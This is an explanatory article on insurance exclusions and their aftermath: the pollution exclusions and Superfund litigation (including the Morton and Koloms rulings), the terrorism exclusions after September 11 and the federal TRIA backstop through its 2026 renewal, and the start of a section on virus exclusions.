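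The result was a 1970 endorsement, which insurers moved into the body of the standard policy in 1973. It excluded harm from the "discharge, dispersal, release or escape" of smoke, fumes, acids, toxic chemicals, waste and other "irritants, contaminants or pollutants" into land, air or water. The exclusion did not apply if the release was "sudden and accidental".

The policy therefore still covered the burst tank, but whether it covered the slow leak depended on the meaning of "sudden". If the word meant "abrupt", the policy did not cover a ten-year leak, but if it meant "unexpected", the policy covered the leak as long as the plant's managers didn't know about it.

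Insurers argued that "sudden" meant abrupt, because "accidental" already meant unexpected and "sudden" had to add something. Policyholders replied that people use "sudden" to mean either abrupt or unexpected, and that courts should read an ambiguous word against the insurer that wrote it. They also pointed out that insurers had told state regulators the clause changed very little. In 1987 a New Jersey appeals court decided that the clause only repeated the test for an occurrence, which left slow leaks covered. The state's supreme court overruled that decision in 1993.

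*Issues Surrounding Insurance Availability* (1987), a study by Congress's General Accounting Office, found no clear trend in the rulings. Disputes over the old policies cost about $300 million a year at their height, according to the law article *Sudden and Accidential Exception to Pollution Exclusion Clause*. The article also cites a RAND Corporation study, which found that a third of what companies spent on the worst waste sites went to lawyers and other costs unrelated to cleanup.

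### Superfund and the old policies

So much money depended on one word because Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), usually called Superfund, in 1980, ten years after insurers wrote the clause. The law required the companies responsible for the country's worst hazardous waste sites to clean them up or repay the government for doing it. It was retroactive, so a company could owe money for waste it had buried decades earlier.

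When several companies' wastes had mixed together, the government could usually collect the whole bill from any one of them, according to GAO's *Insured Pollution Claims Experience*. If the harm could reasonably be divided, a company was liable only for its own part. In 1987 GAO estimated that the number of sites could grow to more than 4,000 and the total cost could reach $80 billion.

Occurrence policies passed these costs back to insurers. Suppose a paint maker's drums begin leaking into groundwater in 1967, and in 1987 the government demands $5 million for the cleanup. The company's 1987 policy excludes pollution, but its policies from 1967 to 1969 have no pollution exclusion, and those from the 1970s exclude pollution except when it is "sudden and accidental." The company can still claim on the old policies, possibly on several for the same leak, because exclusions written in the 1980s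 don't change them.

CGL policies cover sums that the policyholder owes "as damages", and insurers also argued that this meant compensation to an injured person, not the cost of obeying a government cleanup order. Several federal appeals courts agreed. The New Jersey Supreme Court joined the larger group of courts that disagreed, and adopted one judge's remark that "'Damages' means money to most people." An insurer would have had to pay if the state had cleaned up the land and sued the polluter for the cost, so it is hard to see why it should pay nothing when the state ordered the polluter to do the work.

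### Morton and what insurers told regulators

The New Jersey case concerned a mercury-processing plant that operated beside Berry's Creek, near the Hackensack River, from 1929 to 1974. It left an estimated 268 tons of toxic waste in the ground, and part of the creek had the highest mercury concentration ever found in freshwater sediment. After the state won a lawsuit over the cleanup, Morton International, which had inherited the liability, claimed on policies sold between 1961 and 1976.

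The court agreed with the insurers that "sudden" describes a release that begins abruptly, however long it then continues. But it refused to enforce the clause as written because of how insurers had described it to regulators.

In 1970 insurers needed state regulators to approve the clause. They presented it as a clarification of the existing cover, which would continue for injuries that resulted from an accident. According to an account that the District of Columbia Court of Appeals later quoted, insurers promised that accidental pollution would stay insured and only deliberate polluters would lose cover. Nearly every state then approved the clause.

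Read literally, however, the clause removed almost all cover for pollution damage. The New Jersey Supreme Court called the insurers' explanation to regulators "grossly misleading" and noted that insurers had not suggested lowering their prices to match the lost cover. Since only regulators had a real chance to object, the court interpreted the clause as they would reasonably have understood it from that explanation. Under this interpretation, the clause barred cover only if the policyholder had intentionally released a known pollutant.

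Under this rule, the policy covers the slow leak but not the deliberate dumping, even if the plant never expected the waste to cause harm. The clause still narrowed the cover in the 1966 policy, but by much less than its wording suggests.

The supreme court still upheld the lower court's judgment denying Morton cover. State engineers had told the plant's managers in 1956 that their waste was unacceptable, and had pressed them for years to build a treatment plant. The lower court had concluded that the operators must have intended to pollute the creek.

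Lawyers call this approach regulatory estoppel. An insurer that tells regulators in a filing that a clause merely clarifies existing cover cannot later use the clause to take cover away. An obvious objection is that regulators could see the word "sudden" in the clause for themselves. Most courts outside New Jersey have not adopted the doctrine, and courts that refuse to consider a clause's history when its wording is clear cannot apply it in those cases.

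The rule can also bind insurers that did not mislead regulators. In 2020 the New Jersey Appellate Division applied *Morton* to a homeowner's policy after an underground tank leaked into soil and groundwater. According to a law firm's summary, Marshall Dennehey's *New Jersey Appellate Division Clarifies Applicability Standard Pollution Exclusion Cases*, the insurer, Allstate, had apparently told regulators the truth about its own clause. The court held Allstate to *Morton*'s definition anyway. The rule is therefore less like a penalty for misleading regulators than a permanent rewrite of the clause, though it does spare courts from investigating what each insurer said decades ago.

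### The absolute exclusion

By the mid-1980s insurers had given up on the "sudden and accidental" wording. They wrote a new version of the exclusion, which lawyers call the "absolute" pollution exclusion. It first appeared in 1985, and ISO included it in the 1986 CGL forms that reinsurers had pressed for.

The new exclusion has no exception for sudden releases, so it applies to a burst tank as well as a slow leak. Insurers also deleted the requirement that the pollutant escape into land, air or water. They defined "pollutants" as "any solid, liquid, gaseous or thermal irritant or contaminant", including smoke, fumes, chemicals and waste. The exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" an "actual, alleged or threatened" release, and insurers have since used "arising out of" in exclusions for AI.

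Despite its nickname, the exclusion has limits. The version in the apartment company's policy in the *Richardson* case, which the District of Columbia Court of Appeals reprinted in full, applies to releases in four kinds of place:

- premises that the policyholder owns, rents or occupies, or once did;
- sites where anyone has handled or dumped waste for the policyholder;
- anywhere the pollutants were being transported or treated as the policyholder's waste;
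- job sites where the policyholder's workers or contractors brought the pollutants with them, or were testing for pollution or cleaning it up.

The absolute exclusion does not obviously apply to a manufacturer whose product leaks at a customer's factory. It also exempts heat, smoke and fumes from an accidental fire at the policyholder's premises. Some insurers now add a "total" pollution exclusion, an endorsement meant to close the remaining gaps.

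A separate paragraph addresses Superfund by excluding any cost that results from a government demand to test for pollutants or clean them up, or from a government lawsuit to recover the cost of that work. Insurers therefore no longer needed to argue about whether a cleanup bill counted as "damages".

### Furnaces, drain cleaner and the meaning of "pollutant"

In September 1990 a furnace in a two-story office building in Lincolnshire, Illinois, began giving off carbon monoxide. Several people who worked there fell ill, and six sued the building's owners, Harvey and Nina Koloms, for failing to maintain the furnace. The owners' insurer, American States, agreed to defend them but reserved the right to refuse to pay, then asked a court to rule that the absolute exclusion applied.

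American States had a strong argument from the exclusion's wording alone. Carbon monoxide is a toxic gas, the furnace released it, and the federal government regulates it as an air pollutant. The insurer also relied on *Bernhardt v. Hartford*, a 1994 Maryland decision about a blocked apartment chimney. That court had refused to limit the exclusion to industrial pollution because the word "industrial" does not appear in it. It added that insurers put the same exclusion in policies for non-industrial businesses and even in homeowners' policies. Other courts had applied the exclusion to carbon monoxide from an ice-resurfacing machine at a hockey game.

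The owners did not dispute that the words were ordinary, but they argued that a literal reading would remove most of the policy's coverage, since nearly any substance can irritate or damage something. They quoted a federal appeals court that had imagined someone slipping on spilled Drano, a drain cleaner, or having an allergic reaction to chlorine in a public pool. Both substances are irritants, but few people would call either accident pollution.

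In *American States Insurance Co. v. Koloms* (1997), Justice McMorrow, writing for the Illinois Supreme Court, found for the owners and limited the exclusion to "traditional environmental pollution". The decision relied on the clause's history. Insurers had wanted to avoid the cost of environmental lawsuits and government cleanups, and had rewritten the clause in the 1980s to remove the troublesome exception, not to exclude new kinds of accident.

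American States pointed out that the drafters had deleted the phrase about land, air and water, which suggested that they wanted the clause to reach further. The court thought the phrase had been redundant because "discharge", "dispersal", "release" and "escape" are terms from environmental law and already imply a release into the environment. This is the weakest part of the opinion, because people also say that gas escapes from a furnace. Justice Heiple, dissenting, accused the majority of "contract reconstruction" and concluded that, on its approach, "words have no meaning".

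The owners won only coverage for their legal defense at that stage. The court did not decide whether American States would have to pay damages, because the employees' lawsuits were still pending.

Ohio's supreme court reached a similar result after a carbon monoxide leak at an apartment complex killed one person and injured another. Justice Resnick (2001), in *Andersen v. Highland House Co*, wrote that carbon monoxide from a residential heater is not a pollutant "unless specifically enumerated as such". Insurers could therefore exclude the gas by naming it in the policy.

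By the time Antoinette Richardson's case reached the District of Columbia Court of Appeals in 2003, the highest courts of Illinois, Ohio and Massachusetts had ruled for policyholders on nearly identical facts. The local insurance regulator also supported the policyholders' reading of the clause. The court agreed after considering the whole clause, including its references to waste sites and cleanup orders, and the clause's history.

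In dissent, Judge Glickman objected to both the majority's result and the order of its reasoning. The majority had begun with the clause's history, which Glickman thought the court could not consider at all without a detailed factual record. The majority answered that nobody seriously disputed the history, and that the meaning of words commonly depends on their context. The disagreement mattered because the history made the clause look ambiguous. A judge who starts with the definition of "pollutants" finds the word "fumes" in it and may see no reason to go further.

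Courts divide over accidents like the furnace, which fit the clause's words but have little to do with its purpose. The split is not simply between courts that favor policyholders and courts that favor insurers. The Texas Supreme Court ruled for an insurer in 1995 over fumes that a policyholder accidentally released and that drifted across a town, according to Business Insurance's *Illinois court narrows pollution exclusion* (1997). That release might well count as environmental pollution under the Illinois test too.

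Neither approach is entirely satisfying, because the literal one leads to the Drano problem and the Illinois test depends on a phrase that insurers never wrote. ISO eventually added an exception to the standard CGL form for people hurt inside a building by fumes from its heating equipment. Courts must still decide case by case whether the exclusion applies to other indoor chemicals.

### The market for replacement cover

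Unlike reactor owners, companies that handled pollutants had no insurance pool ready to replace the cover they lost. Some insurers had sold separate "environmental impairment" policies since the 1970s, but that market shrank just as insurers introduced the absolute exclusion.

In its 1987 study, GAO found only one insurer that actively marketed pollution cover, American International Group (AIG). AIG had offered limits of up to $20 million between 1980 and 1984, then halved them because reinsurance became scarce. By 1987 it had raised the maximum to about $12.5 million a year. The Pollution Liability Insurance Association, a group of insurers, reinsured its members' pollution policies, but most members sold them only as a favor to existing customers. The group had shrunk from 48 members in 1984 to 18. GAO identified only two reinsurers that openly took pollution risks, though brokers said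 others did so quietly to avoid attracting more requests.

More than 100,000 companies produced or handled hazardous substances, and only a few hundred had AIG policies. AIG had approved about 2,000 applicants in a year, but only 400 bought a policy. Its officials thought the rest had probably found the price too high or the cover too narrow.

GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1988) measured the decline by surveying landfills and other land disposal sites for hazardous waste. The table shows the results for policies that covered only gradual pollution, which had caused most of the problems.

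| Gradual-pollution cover | 1982 | 1984 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | 7 | 19 | 12 |
| Policies | 14 | 76 | 17 |
| Total cover | $232 million | $1.39 billion | $212 million |
| Median price per $1,000 of cover | $1.20 | $2.70 | $13.17 |

At the median price, $6 million of cover cost about $7,200 in 1982 and $79,000 in 1986. Twelve insurers were left in 1986, but eight of them wrote only one policy each. Policies that combined sudden and gradual cover held up better, with total cover staying near $1 billion between 1984 and 1986, but their median price rose from $3 to almost $20 per $1,000.

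Insurers blamed the law for their withdrawal from pollution coverage, telling GAO that courts had made them pay for damage their policies were never meant to include. They also said that a leak at a hazardous waste site was almost certain, so it was not the kind of chance event that insurance covers. Critics pointed instead to insurers' price cuts in the early 1980s, made to attract premiums that they could invest at high interest rates, and to the heavy losses that followed. GAO concluded in 1988 that falling profits had contributed to the withdrawal, but it could not tell whether the new prices were reasonable because insurers did not report pollution losses separately.

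Claims data did not settle the argument either. Insurers supplied the cost of 200 pollution claims they had closed in 1985, and the average was modest, at about $33,000. But about 11,900 claims were still open, and insurers said the cheap ones had closed first.

AIG's choices suggest that future pollution was easier to insure than past pollution. The company inspected each site, studied how the owner managed its waste, and sold claims-made policies that limited its exposure to old damage. It refused to insure older underground tanks and closed hazardous waste sites. An insurer with the same information in 1968 could have done much the same, but by the 1980s the old damage had already occurred.

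The market had recovered only slightly by 1991. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1994) surveyed companies that treated, stored or disposed of hazardous waste and found that 24 insurers provided some form of pollution cover that year. One of them, AIG's National Union, provided about 77% of the cover, and the next largest, Planet, provided 4%. For land disposal companies, the median price of combined cover had risen about 29% since 1986, to more than $25 per $1,000.

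About 70% of the insured sites reported policies that excluded pollution that had begun before the policy did, and about 80% reported exclusions for radioactive and toxic materials. Of the companies that had tried to buy cover since 1982, 44% had been refused at least once. GAO warned that insurers may have refused some of them because their sites were badly run, not because insurance was scarce.

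### Meeting the rules without insurance

The shortage made it harder for hazardous waste companies to comply with federal law. Under a 1976 law on hazardous waste, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required sites to prove that they could compensate people they harmed. Each company had to show at least $1 million per accident and $2 million a year for sudden pollution. Landfills and similar sites needed another $3 million per incident and $6 million a year for gradual pollution. A company that could not comply had to stop operating, and Congress set November 1985 as the deadline for land disposal sites.

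Companies could meet the requirement without insurance by passing a "financial test" showing that they owned enough to pay the claims themselves. From 1982 to 1984, about two-thirds of land disposal companies used insurance, alone or alongside the test. By 1986 only 42% did, according to GAO, and most used the test instead. That year the EPA began accepting a guarantee from a parent company. In 1988 it added letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay, as well as trust funds, surety bonds and guarantees from other companies.

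Some companies bought "fronting" policies, in which the deductible equaled the limit, so the policyholder had to repay the insurer for every dollar of a claim. The insurer often demanded a letter of credit to guarantee repayment. The country's two largest hazardous waste disposal companies had similar arrangements with AIG that satisfied state insurance requirements, though neither the companies nor AIG regarded the policies as real insurance.

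Fronting protects victims even if the polluter goes bankrupt, because the insurer must still pay, whereas the financial test protects them only while the company stays financially healthy. Large companies can pass the test easily, but small ones often cannot. About a third of the sites in the 1988 study had left the land disposal business since 1982, and smaller companies were more likely to give the lack of insurance as a reason. Some of these companies may have been the ones regulators most wanted to close. In 1991 almost 8% of the companies that GAO surveyed had no cover for accidental pollution.

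Superfund also required the EPA to write similar rules for factories and other businesses outside the waste industry. Seven years later, GAO reported that the agency had not written them and had no timetable for doing so. A manufacturer could therefore lose its pollution cover in 1986 without having to replace it.

Some companies tried to insure one another. Two company-owned insurers, ACE and XL, had about 300 participants each by 1987. ACE covered sudden pollution only above losses of $100 million, and XL only above $25 million. Two smaller groups failed to set up shared insurers. The waste industry's plan collapsed in 1986 because a few very large companies and many small ones could not agree on what each should pay. A plan for very large manufacturers failed the next year when companies would not put up the starting capital.

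### The specialist market today

Companies can now buy specialist environmental policies. The association of state insurance regulators lists cover for historic contamination, mold, lead paint, asbestos and the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease (NAIC, 2022). There are also policies for mortgage lenders, real estate agents and developers whose properties turn out to be contaminated. Some of these policies cover the hazards that insurers most wanted to avoid in the 1980s.

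Insurers returned to covering pollution on terms that prevent a repeat of the Superfund claims. A typical pollution policy is claims-made, and the policyholder must also report the claim to the insurer before the policy ends. Environmental Expert's *The New Environmental Insurance Products* explains that these terms all but prevent a company from claiming on several years' policies for the same leak. A company also needs to keep renewing, because if a slow leak is discovered a few years after it stops buying cover, neither its old pollution policy nor its CGL policy is likely to pay.

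Many companies don't buy specialist pollution cover. IRMI's *Avoid Common Mistakes That Lead to Uninsured Environmental Loss*, an insurance trade commentary, puts the share of commercial buyers who are uninsured or badly underinsured for pollution at 95%, despite what it calls an "oversupply" of cover. The figure looks more like an informed guess than a count, but NAIC also reports that many policyholders wrongly believe their general liability and property policies cover pollution. If so, the main obstacle is now that buyers don't know they need the cover, rather than that insurers refuse to sell it.

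Even specialist insurers can face claims for a risk their policies did not mention. The NAIC believes that many of the claims on environmental policies in 2020 may have come from COVID-19, under policies that did not exclude viruses. Many of those insurers then added a virus exclusion or cut the limit for viral contamination.

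## Terrorism: the exclusions of 2001–2002 and the federal backstop

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from most commercial policies in less than four months, whereas excluding pollution from the CGL policy had taken them sixteen years. Reinsurers, which had paid most of the loss, refused to cover another one, and nearly every state regulator let insurers do the same. The exclusion lasted less than a year, until Congress overrode it in November 2002 and promised to pay part of the losses from future attacks. That promise is still in force.

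### Free cover before the attacks

Most American businesses had silent terrorism cover in 2001 under their all-risks policies, at no extra charge. According to NAIC, insurers did not consider terrorism when they priced a policy because past losses had been fairly small and offered little data. This did not change after the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. NAIC also notes that terrorists try to do as much damage as possible and that attacks concentrate losses in one place. Both were already good reasons to charge for the cover in 1993.

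The 2001 attacks cost insurers about $32.5 billion, which is about $59 billion in 2024 dollars according to the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office in its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). The previous record insured loss was $19 billion, from Hurricane Andrew in 1992. About a third of the 2001 payout replaced lost business income, and 30% paid for damaged property. Workers' compensation, life, airline and general liability policies also paid out billions.

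Some insurers first considered refusing claims under the war exclusions in their policies, but IRMI reports that they quickly dropped the idea.

### From reinsurers to the standard forms

Reinsurers paid about two-thirds of the $32.5 billion in insurance claims from the September 11 attacks, leaving insurers with roughly $11 billion. About 70% of reinsurance treaties expired at the end of 2001, and reinsurers announced well before then that they would renew only if the new treaties excluded terrorism. Without terrorism reinsurance, insurers would have owed the full $32.5 billion if another attack had caused the same damage, about three times what they had paid in 2001.

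State regulators do not review reinsurance treaties, so they could not stop reinsurers from leaving. Insurers asked Congress to take the reinsurers' place and, in case it did not, asked the states for permission to exclude terrorism. ISO filed its first wording in mid-November 2001 and proposed that it take effect on January 1, when many of the new treaties began, although it usually gives regulators and insurers several months.

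The first version of the exclusion defined terrorism very broadly. It included any use or threat of force, any dangerous act and any interference with an electronic or mechanical system, if the effect was to intimidate a government, cause chaos among civilians or disrupt part of the economy. Such an act also counted if its apparent motive was political, religious, social or economic. IRMI pointed out that throwing a brick through the window of a rival party's headquarters would count as terrorism under this definition. Some state regulators worried that insurers could use it to refuse claims from victims of hate crimes.

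ISO consulted the regulators and wrote a narrower version, which dropped the references to chaos and revenge and generally applied only to large attacks. Congress adjourned in December without passing any of the proposals for federal reinsurance. On December 21 the NAIC recommended that the states approve the revised wording.

### The $25 million threshold

ISO wrote one endorsement for property policies and another for CGL policies. They shared a definition of terrorism but measured the size of an attack differently.

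| | Property policies | CGL policies |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion applies if the attack causes | More than $25 million of insured damage, including lost income | More than $25 million of insured damage, or death or serious injury to 50 people |
| Where damage counts | The United States, its territories and Canada | Anywhere in the world |
| Related attacks within 72 hours | Count as one | Count as one |
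| Nuclear, biological or chemical attacks | Excluded at any size | Excluded at any size |

The $25 million threshold applied to the total insured losses from an attack, across all policies and insurers. Suppose a truck bomb does $30 million of insured damage, nearly all of it to two office towers. A sandwich shop across the street has $60,000 of broken windows and lost sales. The shop's insurer owes nothing because the total is over the threshold. If the towers had been sturdier and the total had been $20 million, the insurer would have owed the shop $60,000, less any deductible.

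Once the damage from an attack passed $25 million, the exclusion removed cover for all of it, including the first $25 million. The shop's owner could not know whether the policy would pay until adjusters had added up everyone else's losses. Damage in different cities could also count toward the same total. If one group's bombs caused $15 million of damage in Chicago on Monday and $12 million in Denver on Wednesday, the total would be $27 million and businesses in both cities would lose their cover.

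The design made sense for insurers because it targeted correlated losses and left small attacks covered, but the shop loses the same $60,000 whether the attack is large or small.

The exclusion had no threshold for attacks with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, partly because somebody had mailed letters containing anthrax in the weeks after September 11. A single contaminated envelope was enough to trigger it. If terrorists bombed a site that stored dangerous chemicals, the insurer owed nothing when releasing the chemicals seemed to be one of the purposes of the attack. If the release seemed unintended, the $25 million threshold applied.

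In 29 states, the law required property policies to be at least as broad as a standard fire policy, which pays for fire damage whatever the cause. If a bomb set a building alight in one of those states, the insurer had to pay for what burned even if the policy excluded terrorism, but not for the rent the owner lost while rebuilding.

The CGL endorsement removed some war cover along with terrorism cover, which was more than its purpose required. The existing war exclusion applied only to liability that a business had taken on by contract, but the endorsement excluded all liability arising from war.

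### Forty-five approvals and two refusals

By early 2002, 45 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and Guam had approved the exclusion. Florida, Georgia and Texas had not yet done so, though ISO expected them to. ISO also let insurers outside its membership use the wording, so the exclusion was close to becoming universal.

California and New York refused. California's regulator gave four reasons:

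- the thresholds were unreasonably low;
- the 72-hour rule might be unfair;
- the exclusion of every biological or chemical attack, however small, was too broad;
- the exclusion might reduce competition.

New York also objected that the $25 million threshold was too low. Two buildings in Manhattan can easily be worth more than that, so the exclusion would have applied to almost any serious bombing there.

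Some of the states that approved the exclusion attached conditions. Several planned to suspend it soon after the federal government provided a backstop, for example 15 days later. Others let insurers use it only if they could document that they had no terrorism reinsurance. These conditions are a sensible response to an insurer that says reinsurers left it no choice, and regulators had asked for nothing similar when they approved the pollution exclusion in 1970. Insurers were also more open than in 1970 about the fact that they were asking to remove cover.

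Approval of the exclusions did not extend to workers' compensation, which pays employees who are hurt at work. State law requires those policies to cover terrorism and does not let insurers cap the total they pay. An insurer that covered 2,000 people in one tower therefore kept the terrorism risk even if its reinsurer had stopped covering it.

A state that refused to allow the exclusion could not bring reinsurers back either, and it could not easily force insurers to sell policies in its riskiest neighborhoods. NAIC lists California and New York, along with the three undecided states, as places where some cover remained available. But commercial rebuilding in New York still stalled for lack of terrorism insurance, Representative Emanuel Cleaver said in a House debate (Congressional Record, 2026).

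### Fourteen months without a backstop

Terrorism cover became scarce and expensive between September 2001 and November 2002. Before the attacks, Chicago's O'Hare airport paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of cover. Afterward, insurers offered it only $150 million for $6.9 million a year, which raised the price of each $1 million of cover from about $170 to $46,000. Airports were an extreme case, and a suburban warehouse would have seen a far smaller increase. According to the NAIC, very few companies had protection against a terrorist attack a year after September 11.

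The damage to the wider economy is harder to measure. Lenders usually require borrowers to insure the buildings they pledge, so an owner without terrorism cover could struggle to get a loan or could breach an existing one. The Real Estate Roundtable, a lobby for property owners, surveyed its members in 2002 and counted more than $15 billion of delayed or canceled projects. The credit-rating agency Moody's downgraded about $4.5 billion of securities backed by commercial mortgages because the buildings lacked terrorism cover. The insurance market Lloyd's of London and several trade groups repeated the general point in letters to Congress in 2026, one of which says commercial real estate finance came to "a virtual halt".

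Most of this evidence comes from groups that wanted a federal program. The country had also just had a recession, which would have stopped some of those projects anyway. Moody's is the most independent of these sources, and its downgrades affected a small part of the mortgage market.

The economist Jeffrey Brown and three colleagues tried a different test, tracking share prices through the events that led Congress to create the backstop. Banks, builders and property companies should have gained most from it, but their shares mostly fell as the backstop became more likely. One explanation they gave was that investors expected the program to get in the way of better private solutions. Share prices reflect only what investors expected, though, and a disappointing version of the bill could have lowered prices even if the economy needed some kind of backstop.

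### How the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act works

President George W. Bush signed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, known as TRIA, on November 26, 2002. The act immediately voided the terrorism exclusions in existing commercial policies, to the extent that they excluded attacks covered by the new program. An insurer could restore its exclusion only if the policyholder agreed in writing or failed to pay the extra premium for terrorism coverage.

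Insurers must also offer terrorism cover with every new policy of a type the program includes, on terms that do not differ materially from those of the rest of the policy. The business can decline the offer. The Act does not set a price, although state rules on insurance rates may limit it.

Because terrorism cover has to match the terms of the rest of the policy, an exclusion that applies to ordinary accidents can apply to terrorism too. If a property policy excludes all nuclear contamination, the insurer does not have to cover contamination from a terrorist's radioactive bomb. The older nuclear and pollution exclusions therefore still limit terrorism cover, even though the government would share these losses if an insurer chose to cover them. Workers' compensation is again the exception, because insurers cannot exclude these causes from it.

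The government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security. The attack must have been violent or dangerous, have caused damage in the United States, and have been part of an effort to coerce the public or influence the government. The Treasury secretary cannot certify an attack that caused less than $5 million of insured losses or, except for workers' compensation, one that was part of a war declared by Congress.

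Insurers and the government share the cost of a certified attack. Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion in premiums last year from the kinds of policy the program covers, and a certified attack costs it $500 million. It first pays a deductible of 20% of those premiums, or $200 million. The government pays 80% of the remaining $300 million, or $240 million. The insurer pays the other $60 million, so it bears $260 million in total.

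Insurers would have paid much less under the original terms. The table applies the rules for 2003 and 2026 to the same insurer and the same loss.

| | 2003 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deductible, as a share of the previous year's premiums | 7% | 20% |
| Government's share above the deductible | 90% | 80% |
| Insurer pays | $113 million | $260 million |
| Government pays | $387 million | $240 million |

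The government pays nothing unless certified attacks cost the industry more than $200 million in a year. This rule matters most to small insurers. An insurer with $100 million of premiums has a deductible of $20 million. But if it loses $150 million in an attack that affects no other insurer's customers, it must pay the full amount, which is a year and a half of premiums.

The program caps covered losses at $100 billion a year. Above that, neither the government nor an insurer that has paid its deductible owes anything more, and policyholders share the money available. The September 11 losses would fit under this cap even in today's dollars, but those from a nuclear explosion in a large city might not.

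The government does not charge insurers for the backstop. Instead, after an attack, the Treasury must recover at least part of what it paid through a surcharge on commercial insurance bills across the country. For a loss as small as the one in the example, the law requires it to collect 140% of its payment, so it would spend $240 million and bring in $336 million. After a much larger attack, the Treasury could choose not to recover part of the money, leaving taxpayers to bear it.

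This explains why the Congressional Budget Office expects a seven-year extension to raise both spending and revenue by several billion dollars and to reduce the deficit by more than $1 billion. The program is more like an emergency loan to insurers than a gift, and commercial policyholders repay it with interest. The subsidy is larger for the worst attacks, because the government can then choose not to require repayment.

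### Price and uptake since 2002

The Treasury has never certified an attack, so the program's payment system is untested in practice. Its record so far is the terrorism cover that insurers have sold.

Businesses were slow to buy terrorism cover at first. The insurance broker Marsh found that only about a quarter of its clients had it in 2003 and almost half in 2004, before the share settled at around 60%. If a lack of cover had been stopping construction across the country, more companies might have bought it as soon as they could. But the owners of large city buildings did need it for their loans, and they would make up only a small share of the companies counted.

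The Federal Insurance Office says in its 2026 report that terrorism cover is generally available and affordable, and that a substantial majority of policies include some. It found a recent decline in uptake but could not tell whether the cause was terrorism risk or the insurance market in general. Places of worship buy the cover more often than other policyholders and pay a larger share of their premium for it.

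Insurers earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, or about $2.8 billion a year. This was between 1% and 2% of all premiums for the kinds of policy the program covers. There have been no certified losses so far, but another attack on the scale of September 11 would cost nearly as much as insurers collected in those 23 years. Some of the money also went to reinsurers and ordinary expenses.

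Insurers set the 1% to 2% price knowing that the government would pay most of a very large loss, so it is not a reliable estimate of the risk of terrorism. Without the program, they would presumably charge more or sell less.

### Does the backstop crowd out private insurance?

Private reinsurers have to charge for the risk they take, while the government charges nothing in advance. Critics argue that reinsurers can't compete with this and that the private market never grew as large as it might have. The Treasury made a similar argument in 2005, when it told Congress that extending the program unchanged would probably hold back the private market. Jaffee's point that shareholders can spread rare disasters across many companies also supports this argument, because it implies that private investors could eventually have supplied much of the money. Critics also argue that cheap cover gives owners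 less reason to spend on security or to avoid obvious targets.

Congress responded by extending the program while making insurers pay more, and it raised their share again in later renewals. This left private reinsurers free to sell cover for the deductible and for the insurer's 20% share of losses above it. The Federal Insurance Office now reports that it has found no part of the program that discourages private cover, either in its data or through the people it consulted. Congress's changes and the growth of insurers' premiums have also generally reduced what the government would have to pay.

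The 14 months after September 11 are weaker evidence that private insurers will not cover terrorism by themselves than supporters of the backstop claim. That period came just after a record loss, and insurers often return to a risk once they have rebuilt their capital. Lloyd's says it led the development of separate terrorism policies in the United States in the days after the attacks, so the private market had not disappeared completely.

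Cover for nuclear, biological and chemical attacks is better evidence for the program's supporters. The government would share these losses on the same terms as any others, but many insurers still exclude them. Crowding out can't explain these exclusions, since the insurers don't want the risk even with free federal help above the deductible. For ordinary bombings, the evidence is inconclusive because the program has run continuously since 2002, apart from a 12-day lapse in January 2015, and nobody knows how large a private market would have grown without it.

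### Renewals and the vote of December 2026

Congress created the program for three years and renewed it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. It now expires on December 31, 2027. State regulators still support the program, which NAIC (2026) described to the Treasury in May as an effective partnership between government and private insurers.

On June 29, 2026, the House voted 373 to 15 to extend the federal terrorism backstop through 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The bill would also require the Treasury to announce within 30 days that it was reviewing an attack, then decide whether to certify it within 90 days of the announcement. If the Treasury lacked information, it could take up to a year from the date of the damage. A decision to certify would be final, and after the deadline the Treasury could no longer certify the attack. The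 minimum insured loss for certification would rise from $5 million to $10 million in 2029.

These details affect many businesses that decline terrorism cover, because their policies exclude only certified attacks. Such a business can claim for a bombing under its ordinary policy unless the Treasury certifies the attack, which allows insurers that sold terrorism cover to get federal money. The current law sets no deadline for the decision, and the Treasury never certified the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. A higher minimum would help some of these businesses, since their insurers could no longer refuse claims from attacks that cost between $5 million and $10 million. Cleaver also said in the House debate that the changes would guard against "capricious use" of the program.

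The Senate passed its own bill by unanimous consent on September 28, according to Hemenway's *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026). As introduced in April, the U.S. Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) extended the program through 2034 and updated the dates for collecting surcharges, but did not change the certification rules. Lloyd's and the US Chamber of Commerce had said they preferred a simple extension, and Lloyd's worried that even small changes could disrupt the market.

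The House plans to vote on the Senate's bill on Tuesday, December 8, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *House to Vote on Postal Facility Namings, Stock Trading Ban* (2026). Passage will require a two-thirds majority, which the House's own bill easily exceeded in June. If the House passes the Senate's bill unchanged, it will go to the president. If Congress does not finish by early January, both bills will lapse and the new Congress will have to start again, with less than a year before the program expires. Insurers wanted a decision in 2026 because most policies they sell during 2027 will still be in force in 2028, and some construction projects will take much longer.

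## Pandemics: virus exclusions without a public backstop

An exclusion does not necessarily lead to a public scheme, even after a catastrophe. Congress overrode the terrorism exclusion within a year. It has not overridden the virus exclusions that insurers began adding to property policies after 2003, even though COVID-19 closed much of the economy in 2020 and most businesses could not insure the income they lost.

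### The virus exclusion of 2006

Virus exclusions began appearing in policies after SARS, a sometimes fatal respiratory disease, spread from China to other countries in 2003, according to *Insuring against a Pandemic* (2020), a House Financial Services Committee staff memo. ISO filed a standard version on July 6, 2006, and proposed that it take effect on January 1, 2007. *New Endorsements Filed to Address Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus* (Podoshen, 2006) announced the endorsement to insurers. Under it, a property policy does not pay for loss "caused by or resulting from any virus, bacterium or other microorganism" that can make people ill. The exclusion applies to lost income as well as damaged property, and to closures ordered by a public authority.

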